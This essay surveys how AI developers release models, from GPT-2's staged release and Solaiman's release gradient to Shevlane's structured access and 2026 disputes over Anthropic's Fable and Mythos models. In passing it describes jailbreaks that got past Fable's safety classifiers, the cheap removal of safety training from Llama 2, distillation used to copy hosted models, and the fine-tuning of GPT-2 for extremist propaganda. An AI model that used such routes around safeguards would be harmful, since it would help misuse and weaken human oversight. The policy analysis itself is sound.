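# Degrees of access to AI models: staged release, structured access and open weights

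## Releasing a model in stages: the example of GPT-2

A company that has trained an AI model can keep it private, let other people use it on the company's own computers, or let them download it. It can offer use or download to everyone, or only to people it has approved. The choice affects how easily criminals can misuse the model, how well outside researchers can study it, and how much power stays with the few organizations able to build such systems. It also determines what the developer can still control or take back after the release.

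### Weights, APIs and downloads

A language model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, which start out as arbitrary values. During training, the model predicts the next word in a passage of text, and a program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. This repeats over a huge quantity of text. The final numbers are the model's weights. Developers usually state a model's size in parameters, a term that the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies to weights and a few other learned values. Anyone who has the file, the fairly short program that runs it and a powerful enough computer can use the model without anything further from the company that trained it.

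Most users never handle the weights. They type into a website, which sends their text to the provider's servers. The model runs there, and the website shows the answer. An API (application programming interface) lets outside programs send requests to the model, which stays on the provider's machines.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) explains how these differences affect control over a model. A website generally lets people do little more than enter a prompt and read a reply. An API can offer more, including fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. In both cases the provider can watch for risky activity, limit the number of requests and cut a user off. The provider can't do this when users download the model and run it themselves, and those users can also weaken or remove its safety controls, such as content filters. The largest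 models are harder to run this way because they need hardware that few people own. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

### Canary releases

Software companies have long reduced the risk of a new version by giving it to a few users first. Engineers call this a canary release, after the caged canaries that miners took underground because gas would overcome the birds first.

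Suppose an online shop has a million customers a day, each making one payment, and a bug in its new checkout page makes one payment in five fail. If the shop switches everyone to the new page at once, 200,000 payments fail. If it switches only 1% of customers, or 10,000 people, about 2,000 payments fail. The engineers see that payments fail more often on the new page than on the old one, so they switch those customers back. They fix the bug and try 1% again. This time the two groups have similar results, so the engineers go to 10%, where other faults may appear because some show up only under heavy load. The shop withdraws the new page again if errors rise, and otherwise switches everyone to it.

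All this relies on two things: the developer can see what happens, and the developer can roll back.

A fault in a partial release can be hard to spot. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the error rate for the whole service is 1%, which could pass for ordinary noise. Engineers must therefore count errors separately for the old and new versions. They should also be wary of switching everyone at once and comparing the day before with the day after, because people use a service differently on a Sunday and a Monday, whichever version is running.

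Rolling back is easy on the company's own servers, because the engineers can route users to the old version, which is still running. According to *Canary Release* (2014), an explainer on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, it is harder when the software is installed on users' own computers, because the developer has less control over which version they run.

AI companies that host their models can still detect problems after release and fix them, though detection can be slow. In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, all resolved by 20 April. The model weights had not changed. Each change had reached a different share of traffic on its own schedule, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of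 Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), so users described very different symptoms.

### GPT-2 in four stages

The best-known staged release of a language model began on 14 February 2019, when the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. By current standards it was a weak model. OpenAI reported that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on well-covered subjects such as Brexit only about half its samples were reasonable. But it could write coherently for a page or more, which was new, and OpenAI decided not to publish it.

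*Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives OpenAI's reasons for limiting the release of GPT-2. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and faked or abusive posts. It therefore published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but wrote that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

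At this point OpenAI had not announced a sequence of stages and had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It began using the term "staged release" in May, in what MIT Technology Review described that August as a revision of OpenAI's stance. OpenAI defined the term as the gradual release of a family of models over time, so that people could study each model and its effects before the next came out.

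| Date in 2019 | Parameters released | Share of full model | What happened to the larger versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | OpenAI kept them |
| May | 355 million | 23% | OpenAI shared them with partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Four research organizations studied the full model |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | None remained |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later restated them. The November date comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).)

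Each of the four organizations studied a different question. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon built tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined how detectable the model's output remained after fine-tuning.

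In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell study judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects the work of a human and a model together. OpenAI wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models. By November, it had credibility ratings for different model sizes, which averaged 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full model. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model.

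That is reasonable, but the larger increase, 0.65 points against 0.19, came with the move from 355 to 774 million parameters, which OpenAI had already made in August. When a developer judges each stage only by how much it adds to the previous one, every release makes the next easier to justify.

Credibility was only part of the danger, since downloading a model also lets people fine-tune it. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the resulting models could generate propaganda for each.

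Detectors of machine-written text were meant to help, but they were not accurate enough. In August OpenAI put the accuracy of existing methods in the low to mid-90s percent, while a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text. It would catch 95 of the machine's posts but wrongly flag 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about ten. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to recognize, but that detectors became more accurate and robust when trained on larger models' output. It said it published the full weights to help detection, and conceded that publishing the detector would help adversaries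 evade it.

After nine months, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no working code or cases, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Jack Clark, who had co-written the February announcement, said in 2024 that it is hard to foresee when harms will arrive and how severe they will be. He called this a big problem when people use imagined future risks to justify present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024).

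### What replication did to the plan

OpenAI was withholding one model file, but it could not stop others from making a similar one, and some began trying within weeks.

In June 2019, Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, posted *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He described spending about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money to train a model as large as the full GPT-2, on computing power that Google lent to researchers for free. He said he would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind, and in August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size.

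Later that month, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their own version of GPT-2 and put the weights online. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues valued the cloud computing at about $50,000 and reported that their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most test datasets. They argued that delaying release works only if the model is hard to copy, and that two students with no background in language modeling had copied it. They also thought publication would help defenders, since such models were the best tool for spotting machine-written text.

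OpenAI came to much the same view of detection, and indirectly used the students' work. Its November detector was a modified version of RoBERTa, a Facebook language model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) lists RoBERTa among the models that drew on OpenWebText, the dataset Gokaslan and Cohen had built to imitate OpenAI's unpublished one. Downloads of OpenWebText peaked at about 1.2 million a month in early 2023.

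The delay had some effect even though other groups replicated GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five such groups, but most of the field was holding back on releases. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar staged approaches. The startup AI21 Labs released its text generator only at a size that was already public. OpenAI got some of the restraint it had asked for, for about six months, until one capable group disagreed.

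Other developers' ability to build similar models also affected OpenAI's release decisions. In May, OpenAI published its 345-million-parameter model partly because others could train one themselves. By November, other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2, so holding back the last version could prevent very little. OpenAI still completed the staged release, mainly to give the field a test case of the full process. The cost of training a copy kept falling, and by May 2024, as Willison noted, one rented server could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

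### Where the software analogy fails

Like a canary release, a staged release moves slowly so that problems can surface early. But in a canary release, an online shop gives the same new page to a few people first, while OpenAI released four different GPT-2 models in turn, each to everyone.

This weakens the evidence from each stage. If a checkout page works for 1% of customers, it will probably work for the rest, because it is the same page. Nine months with little sign of misuse of the smaller models is much weaker evidence about a bigger one, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as output became more reliable and coherent. There was also no comparison group, because everyone could download each new model on the same day. That left only the before-and-after comparison that Google's engineers distrust.

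OpenAI could see little of how people used GPT-2, because developers don't receive usage logs from downloaded models. It had to rely partly on inference, and the factors it weighed in May included "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses".

OpenAI also could not withdraw a model it had already released. In August it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million model, might change its plan to publish the full one. But it could only cancel the next stage, and everyone who had downloaded the 774-million model would still have had it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk from published weights as irreversible, and says that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

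The partnerships were the part of the GPT-2 plan that most resembled a canary release, though they drew the least attention. OpenAI gave the full model to a few organizations under a legal agreement before releasing it to everyone, and it could still decide against publication after hearing what they had found.

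## Solaiman's gradient from fully closed to fully open

By early 2023, developers were releasing models in many ways besides the one OpenAI had tried with GPT-2. Some published a few sample images and kept the model private, some sold access through an API, and some released everything. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, looked at releases from 2018 to 2022 and arranged the options on a "gradient" from fully closed to fully open. This was an alternative to treating every model as either open or closed, as the debate had done.

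### What a developer can release

Solaiman sorts the parts of an AI system by what outsiders can do with them. Access to the model lets people query it, adapt it or study its weights. They can better judge its risks with components such as the training data, documentation of how the developer collected it, and the results of the developer's own tests. Components such as the training code, the settings, and a technical paper on the process help them build a copy.

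The groups overlap because the original training data, which Solaiman lists under risk analysis, is also needed to rebuild exactly the same model. So a developer who publishes the data to let critics check it for bias also helps anyone who wants to copy the model. Developers may hold back data to protect privacy or intellectual property, and training code to keep an advantage over competitors or prevent misuse.

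### The six levels

| Level | What outsiders get | Solaiman's example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with samples | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | A series of releases over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use of the model through a website or chat app | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Use through their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
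| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component | BLOOM, a language model by the research community BigScience |

Each example is listed at the level its developer first chose. According to Solaiman, more open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks are harder to control. Outsiders can judge a fully closed image generator only by the pictures its developer picks, and the developer can pick animals and silhouettes, which reveal little about how the model depicts people. They can look for faults in a hosted model themselves, and the developer can still act on what they find. For example, Meta put a demo of its language model Galactica online in 2022 and took it down within three days, after the public pointed to risks such as disinformation.

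Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer has much weaker remedies. Sites such as Hugging Face can delete the model from their pages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But deletion doesn't remove copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere.

Solaiman asks developers to weigh six considerations:

- whether a release leaves power with a few large companies
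- whether the system works worse for some groups of people or harms them
- how people might misuse it, deliberately or not
- who can audit it
- who is accountable if it causes harm
- whose values decide which uses and outputs to block

The paper has no rule for combining these, so two developers could weigh all six and still choose opposite ends of the gradient.

### The trend from 2018 to 2022

Solaiman found that limited and closed releases of language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally toward the open end of the gradient, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind accounted for most of the closed systems, and OpenAI most often chose an intermediate level of access. The most open releases came mainly from smaller organizations founded to promote openness.

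Developers may have kept larger models more closed because those models needed more caution, as Solaiman suggests. But large companies built many of them and also had commercial reasons to keep them closed, so it's unclear from this pattern which motive mattered more. Some large models, such as OPT-175B with its 175 billion parameters, were exceptions.

The size pattern no longer holds. By early 2025, anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, more than 60 times the size of Solaiman's six-billion-parameter mark. That August, OpenAI published its first open-weight models since GPT-2. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a UK government institute found the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Keeping a model closed may therefore delay the spread of similar cyber abilities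 by only a few months.

### Who, what and when

Five of the six levels describe what people outside the company receive, but "gradual or staged" describes a schedule, which makes the order inconsistent. GPT-2 sits next to fully closed, although anyone could download and keep its smallest version from the first day. Midjourney sits nearer the open end, although its users never receive the weights and its developer can shut the service down. The gradient therefore puts these two in the wrong order for judging what a developer can take back.

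The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a later list of seven levels, which leaves out staged release. The report describes that separately as release to progressively larger groups, which is closer to a canary release than OpenAI's plan was. The list puts BLOOM one level below fully open because its license forbids some uses. Solaiman notes that such licenses are hard to enforce once people have the model.

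Solaiman also treats gating, which limits access to approved people, as a separate choice rather than a level. Developers can gate hosted, API and downloadable models alike. Gating works best when the developer hosts the model and can revoke a user's access, although approved users can still share a password or a screen. Users who have downloaded the weights can also send the whole model to someone else. Solaiman therefore calls gated downloads technically unreliable, but acknowledges that they present some barrier to sharing.

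A description of a release therefore needs three answers.

| Question | Possible answers | GPT-2, 2019 | Stable Diffusion, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access? | Nobody outside, approved people, or everyone | Everyone, with partners getting larger versions early | Testers and approved researchers, then everyone |
| What do they get? | Hosted use, an API, weights, or data and code as well | Weights | Hosted use for testers and weights for researchers, then both for everyone |
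| When? | All at once or in steps | Four steps over nine months | Two steps, ending on 22 August |

Stable Diffusion is a model that generates images from written descriptions. The startup Stability AI developed it with outside researchers. The company planned to release it first to researchers and other groups on the chat platform Discord, then fully after testing, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022). Solaiman describes this as hosted access first and weights later, and reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

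Some outsiders could get the weights during the first stage. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* invited researchers to apply for them through Hugging Face, while more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. Solaiman doesn't say who leaked the weights, but every approved download created another copy that could leak.

The leak probably made little difference to who ended up with the model. Stability AI had already promised a public release "soon", and it published the full model on 22 August (Willison 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). But after the leak, the company could no longer stop the release. If the testers had found a serious problem, closing the hosted version would not have taken the leaked weights out of circulation.

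A developer can also change what people get at each step. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what would qualify an AI system as a digital public good, a label for open software, data and content that serves development goals. They treat the timing of access as separate from its extent. A technical developer they interviewed proposed publishing research papers first, then offering an API or a test page, and releasing the weights last.

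This is only one interviewee's suggestion, but it avoids a weakness of the GPT-2 plan, which released a different model at each stage. The developer can watch people use the same model through an API, and can still withdraw it, before releasing the weights, which it can't undo.

Separating these questions also eases Solaiman's trade-off between audits and control. Auditors need access, but the public doesn't have to get the same access at the same time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, "black-box" access, they send prompts and see the answers, with minimal information about the model. At the highest, "white-box" access, they can examine the model's internals and receive comprehensive information about it. A developer could give an evaluator white-box access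 to a model that it never releases. But someone must choose the evaluators, and a short list of approved experts may leave out a person who would have noticed a problem.

### Available but hard to run

Solaiman later criticized the focus on release as too narrow. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguished between a model that is available, because its developer has released it, and one that is accessible, because people can actually use it. They divided accessibility into three parts:

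- **Resourcing** covers the hardware and money that a user needs.
- **Technical usability** covers the interfaces, tools and skills.
- **Utility** covers what the system can do for a given user, such as whether it works in their language.

Llama 3.1 405B shows how much resourcing can matter. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at the original two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes when compressed to one byte each. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the compressed model needs at least eight of these chips, or $200,000 worth. The original needs 11 to load and 12 to handle the longest texts it accepts, which brings the cost to $300,000 before servers and electricity. Stable Diffusion ran on a consumer graphics card with less than 10 gigabytes of memory, which meant that far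 more people could use a leaked copy.

A closed model can be much easier to use than an open one. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman gave the example of a man who used ChatGPT to help plan the attack in which he blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel on 1 January 2025. Solaiman attributed this less to the model than to how easily a person without technical training could use it.

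The distinction is useful, but it mostly adds to the gradient rather than overturning it. Solaiman had already noted the hardware barrier in the 2023 paper and called for simpler interfaces and public investment in computing.

The barrier is also lower than the hardware price suggests, because other companies host Llama 3.1 405B and charge by the amount of text. Solaiman and colleagues listed $5 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that a user sends and $16 per million that the model writes. These companies can monitor and block their customers, which gives them some control that Meta doesn't have. Meta also can't keep the barrier in place, because hardware may get cheaper and engineers may find better ways to compress the model.

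### Who should set the terms

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, object that release gradients describe only the choices of developers. They want regulators or other independent bodies to decide who may use which systems, and they propose three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** covers systems with deliberately limited abilities. Anyone may use them anonymously, and open weights are appropriate.
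- **AI for Exploration** serves research and development. Users may have to register and identify themselves, with stricter checks for more capable systems.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organizations get access, the provider records their use, and the public can't download the weights.

An assessor would give a system a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four measures: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest score decides the result:

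T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a homework assistant scores 1 for capability, field and use, but 3 for autonomy because it can run for days with authority to change a school's records. It would belong in the frontier tier despite its modest abilities. The rule stops a developer from offsetting a dangerous feature with harmless ones, but it also means that one mistaken score can lead to needless restrictions on a useful system.

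Toh and Jain argue for keeping frontier weights private partly because a safety test covers only the version the developer tested. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. This is also a problem for the plan to offer an API before the weights, because months of safe operation on the developer's servers, with the safeguards in place, are little evidence of what people could do with an altered copy.

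Their criticism of the gradient is partly right. Solaiman does consider who gets access, and calls for regulation and an outside body to bring the affected groups together, but the gradient itself leaves the choice with whoever releases the model. The tiers don't replace the gradient, though, because a regulator that puts a system in the frontier tier must still specify a form of access, such as an API without downloads, and the gradient lists those forms. *Beyond the Binary* links the two more closely, with tiers that tie a model's openness to risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

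Regulators would also need to enforce the tiers across borders. If a developer in one country publishes weights that another country reserves for vetted organizations, people in both can download them. Toh and Jain accept that some developers will publish regardless and that weights will sometimes leak. They expect their scheme to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to end it. They also concede that the scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and say that broad access to the middle tier would reduce this concentration without removing it.

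## Shevlane's structured access: use without possession

Solaiman's gradient sets out a developer's options without choosing among them. A year earlier, Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, had argued in *Structured Access* (2022) that the developer of a model that could be dangerous should let people use it but keep the weights. His main example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered only through a website and an API.

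### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Shevlane starts from the fact that software is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share a file of model weights, and on a suitable computer they can also use it to write an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. Publishing the file gives people both the information and the tool, while a developer that runs the model on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the file, much as a keycard lets someone into certain rooms of a building.

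Shevlane argues that developers can't get the same safety from selective disclosure, which means publishing some information about a model and withholding the rest. Selective disclosure works well for facts. A hospital, for example, can publish how many patients it treated without publishing their names. But weights and code are know-how, and the same know-how serves good and bad purposes. Anyone with enough of it to use the model can use it for anything, so Shevlane concludes that no amount of disclosure permits only the good uses.

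He illustrates this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried that its replies were often offensive or biased, so they published the model without the code that produces text. The chatbot couldn't reply without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could get it working, offensive replies included. At best, withholding the code stopped people who weren't determined enough to replace it, but some determined people have bad intentions.

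Shevlane also considers GPT-2's staged release a form of selective disclosure. The smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at writing fake news, so users lost good uses along with bad ones. People could also freely alter the versions they downloaded.

Recipients can also pass on published information, and the developer can't take it back after learning more about the risks. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are clear. Hosting a model instead of publishing it is meant to avoid this problem.

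The point about disclosure is convincing for weights, but a developer that hosts its model must still separate good uses from bad. A request to find flaws in a program may come from the person who maintains it or from someone planning to break in, and the same answer would help both. Hosting does let the developer judge each request individually, with some idea of who is asking. The case for structured access therefore depends on how well the developer's controls work.

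### Controls on use and controls on copying

*Use controls* limit who may use a model, for what, and with which of its capabilities. Developers can build them into the software or into the procedures around it. To prevent medical diagnosis, for instance, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who want to diagnose patients. Google combined the two approaches in a cloud service for analyzing images. Its face recognition worked only on a particular set of celebrities, and Google limited who could use it.

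*Modification and reproduction controls* keep people from escaping the use controls. Without them, a user could retrain the model to restore a capability the developer had left out, or build a similar model with no limits. The basic measure is to keep the weights and training code private and protect them from theft.

Developers can apply both kinds of control to a model that runs on the user's own computer (local deployment) or on the developer's servers (cloud deployment), but they have far more options in the cloud.

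| The developer's aim | Local deployment | Cloud deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Limit who uses the model | Choose the recipients or require a license key | Require a login, and give different users different capabilities |
| Enforce rules | Build limits into the software, with no view of how people use it | Monitor requests, cap their number and block rule-breakers |
| Withdraw a capability later | Wait for a time-limited license to expire | Change the service |
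| Prevent alteration and copying | Encrypt the weights or disguise the model's structure | Keep the weights, and approve or refuse each modification |

Researchers have proposed several protections for local models. In one design, extra weights don't affect normal performance but spoil the model if anyone changes them, which is meant to prevent fine-tuning. In another, the model works well only with a secret key, which the developer can store in protected hardware. Shevlane still calls local control "an uphill struggle". He sees a need for it mainly where the cloud is unsuitable, as in a self-driving car that can't rely on an internet connection.

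A developer that hosts its model in the cloud can regulate uses that would be hard to separate inside the model. OpenAI treated keyword extraction with GPT-3 as generally safe, banned spam, and judged social media posts case by case. It discouraged open-ended chatbots but was likely to accept one that answered only mathematics questions. A programmer could build such a chatbot by putting a few sample questions and answers before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declines to discuss politics. GPT-3 would tend to continue the pattern. OpenAI could see these prompts, so in theory it could notice if the programmer later removed the restriction.

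### One model under two names

Anthropic has applied these ideas on a much larger scale. On 9 June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure. Both are the same new language model with different safeguards. Anthropic (2026) described them as "two configurations" of the model in its system card, a report on safety and capability tests.

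Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable. If they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, they pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and notify the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifiers also look for attempts to copy the model. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the approved cyber defenders. It planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biologists but leave the cybersecurity ones in place.

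Anthropic has kept this arrangement for its current model. Its page on that model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also "the same underlying model". On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Security teams and life scientists apply for fuller access through separate verification programs.

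This is much more selective than withholding the larger GPT-2, but it is still imprecise. At launch, Fable handed off most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, because Anthropic chose overly broad safeguards over a later release.

The classifiers also make mistakes, and people can trick them (jailbreaking). Anthropic therefore blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers still reaches nothing dangerous. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short trial, and Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make developing them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before people use them widely.

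To do that, Anthropic must monitor its users. It keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, and says it uses the data only for safety. Shevlane had suggested monitoring methods that protect privacy. Anthropic is preparing one for business customers that runs automated checks on records kept in the customer's own systems.

### Altering, copying and studying a model

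Shevlane's case would be weaker if developers could publish weights that nobody could misuse. Toh and Jain's evidence that safeguards can be removed cheaply comes mostly from Meta's Llama 2 generation. Those models had ordinary safety training, so the results don't prove that a model designed to resist alteration would fail too. Toh and Jain want regulators to ask, before any open-weight release, whether the safeguards would survive a determined attempt to train them away. A model that passed would undercut Shevlane's claim that people who have the weights have too much leeway. But its developer still couldn't recall it if someone later found a way around the safeguards.

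Even when a developer hosts a model and keeps the weights private, other people can reproduce some of its abilities by training a new model on its answers. AI developers call this distillation. The copier can then publish the new model without safeguards. Shevlane suggested limiting how many requests each user can make. That slows copying, but someone who needs a million answers can get them from a hundred accounts limited to 10,000 each. Anthropic, which has both commercial and safety reasons to fight copying, reports that it has found large-scale attempts to distill Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries, though it gave no figures for how well the copies worked. Hosting also doesn't stop other groups from training a comparable model independently, as the two Brown students did with GPT-2.

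Outside researchers can learn a fair amount without the weights. Shevlane noted that researchers had measured GPT-3's truthfulness and studied its biases through the API alone. For studies of how a model works internally, he proposed that researchers send their analysis code to the developer, which would run it on the model and return the results. Developers could also give researchers logins with deeper access, or let them examine copies saved at earlier points in training. But the more of the model's internals researchers can see, the more they could use to rebuild it.

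Within days of Fable 5's launch, for example, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got around some of the model's safeguards by prompting it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. Hosting the model let Anthropic apply this fix for every user at once. But researchers who depend on a hosted model can lose it at any moment, along with the ability to repeat their experiments. Everyone using Fable 5 lost access on 12 June, three days after its launch.

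### Who gains power

Under structured access, the developer decides who may use a powerful technology and what they may do with it. Shevlane acknowledges that developers may decide badly, especially when they profit from selling access, and may not have to answer for their decisions. Even Toh and Jain say that open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to a neglected language, audit it independently and depend less on a few providers.

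That last benefit also raises a serious objection. A hospital or a small country that builds its services on a hosted model can lose them if the provider raises the price, changes the rules, closes or gives in to outside pressure. If it has its own copy of the weights and the hardware to run them, it can keep the services running. Monitoring and appeals don't solve this, because the provider can still cut the user off while an appeal is pending.

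Shevlane makes three replies, the simplest being that developers don't have to make these decisions alone. Governments or independent bodies could set the rules and require developers to give researchers access. A shared platform could host models from many developers, with experts deciding who gets which capabilities. The platform would also help universities that can't afford to run their own.

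Shevlane also uses a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld to argue that people who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how others use it. If a thousand people download a model that can imitate voices, none of them can stop another from using it for fraud. He argues that democracy in the political sense means deciding together how to use a technology, and that open release makes this harder.

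This is right about open release, but hosting doesn't give users a collective say either. Unless someone outside the company sets the rules, users of a hosted model have less freedom and still no power over others, so the reply works only if that outside governance exists.

Finally, Shevlane argues that wide access may not make people more equal. If handcuffs became widely available, the police would still benefit most, because they have the legal right to make arrests. An employee can't ask to use workplace surveillance software on the boss. The argument fits surveillance well but general-purpose models less well, because a small firm needs no special authority to use a model for translation or programming. Expensive hardware does favor organizations with money, but many of them could also afford to build or buy an alternative if developers kept their weights private.

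### The US government steps in

The US government began to take part in these decisions on 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to test the cyber abilities of AI models through a classified process, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement.

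Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. A provider can separate users only by what it knows about them, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The government had acted after learning of Amazon's findings. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it would comply, but disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, cutting off Fable took little away from attackers. Anthropic has the most to gain from this comparison,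 but anyone can check it on the other developers' models.

Commerce allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One criterion is how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond what existing tools offer, and Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score very low.

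Lawyers disagreed about whether the government had the authority to do this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog was more doubtful, questioning whether Commerce's theory of what counts as an export could support the license requirement the department had imposed on the models themselves.

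On 26 June, OpenAI also limited a release, offering GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request and sharing their names with the government. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration approved a broad launch in July. Adam Conner argues in the article that the export controls were an implicit threat to every developer, which made the framework voluntary in name only. The center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the result as de facto licensing.

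Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he objects to doing it in secret and without rules from Congress. An administration could, for example, name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. He wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to challenge restrictions in court. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. By mid-October the administration still hadn't published the framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

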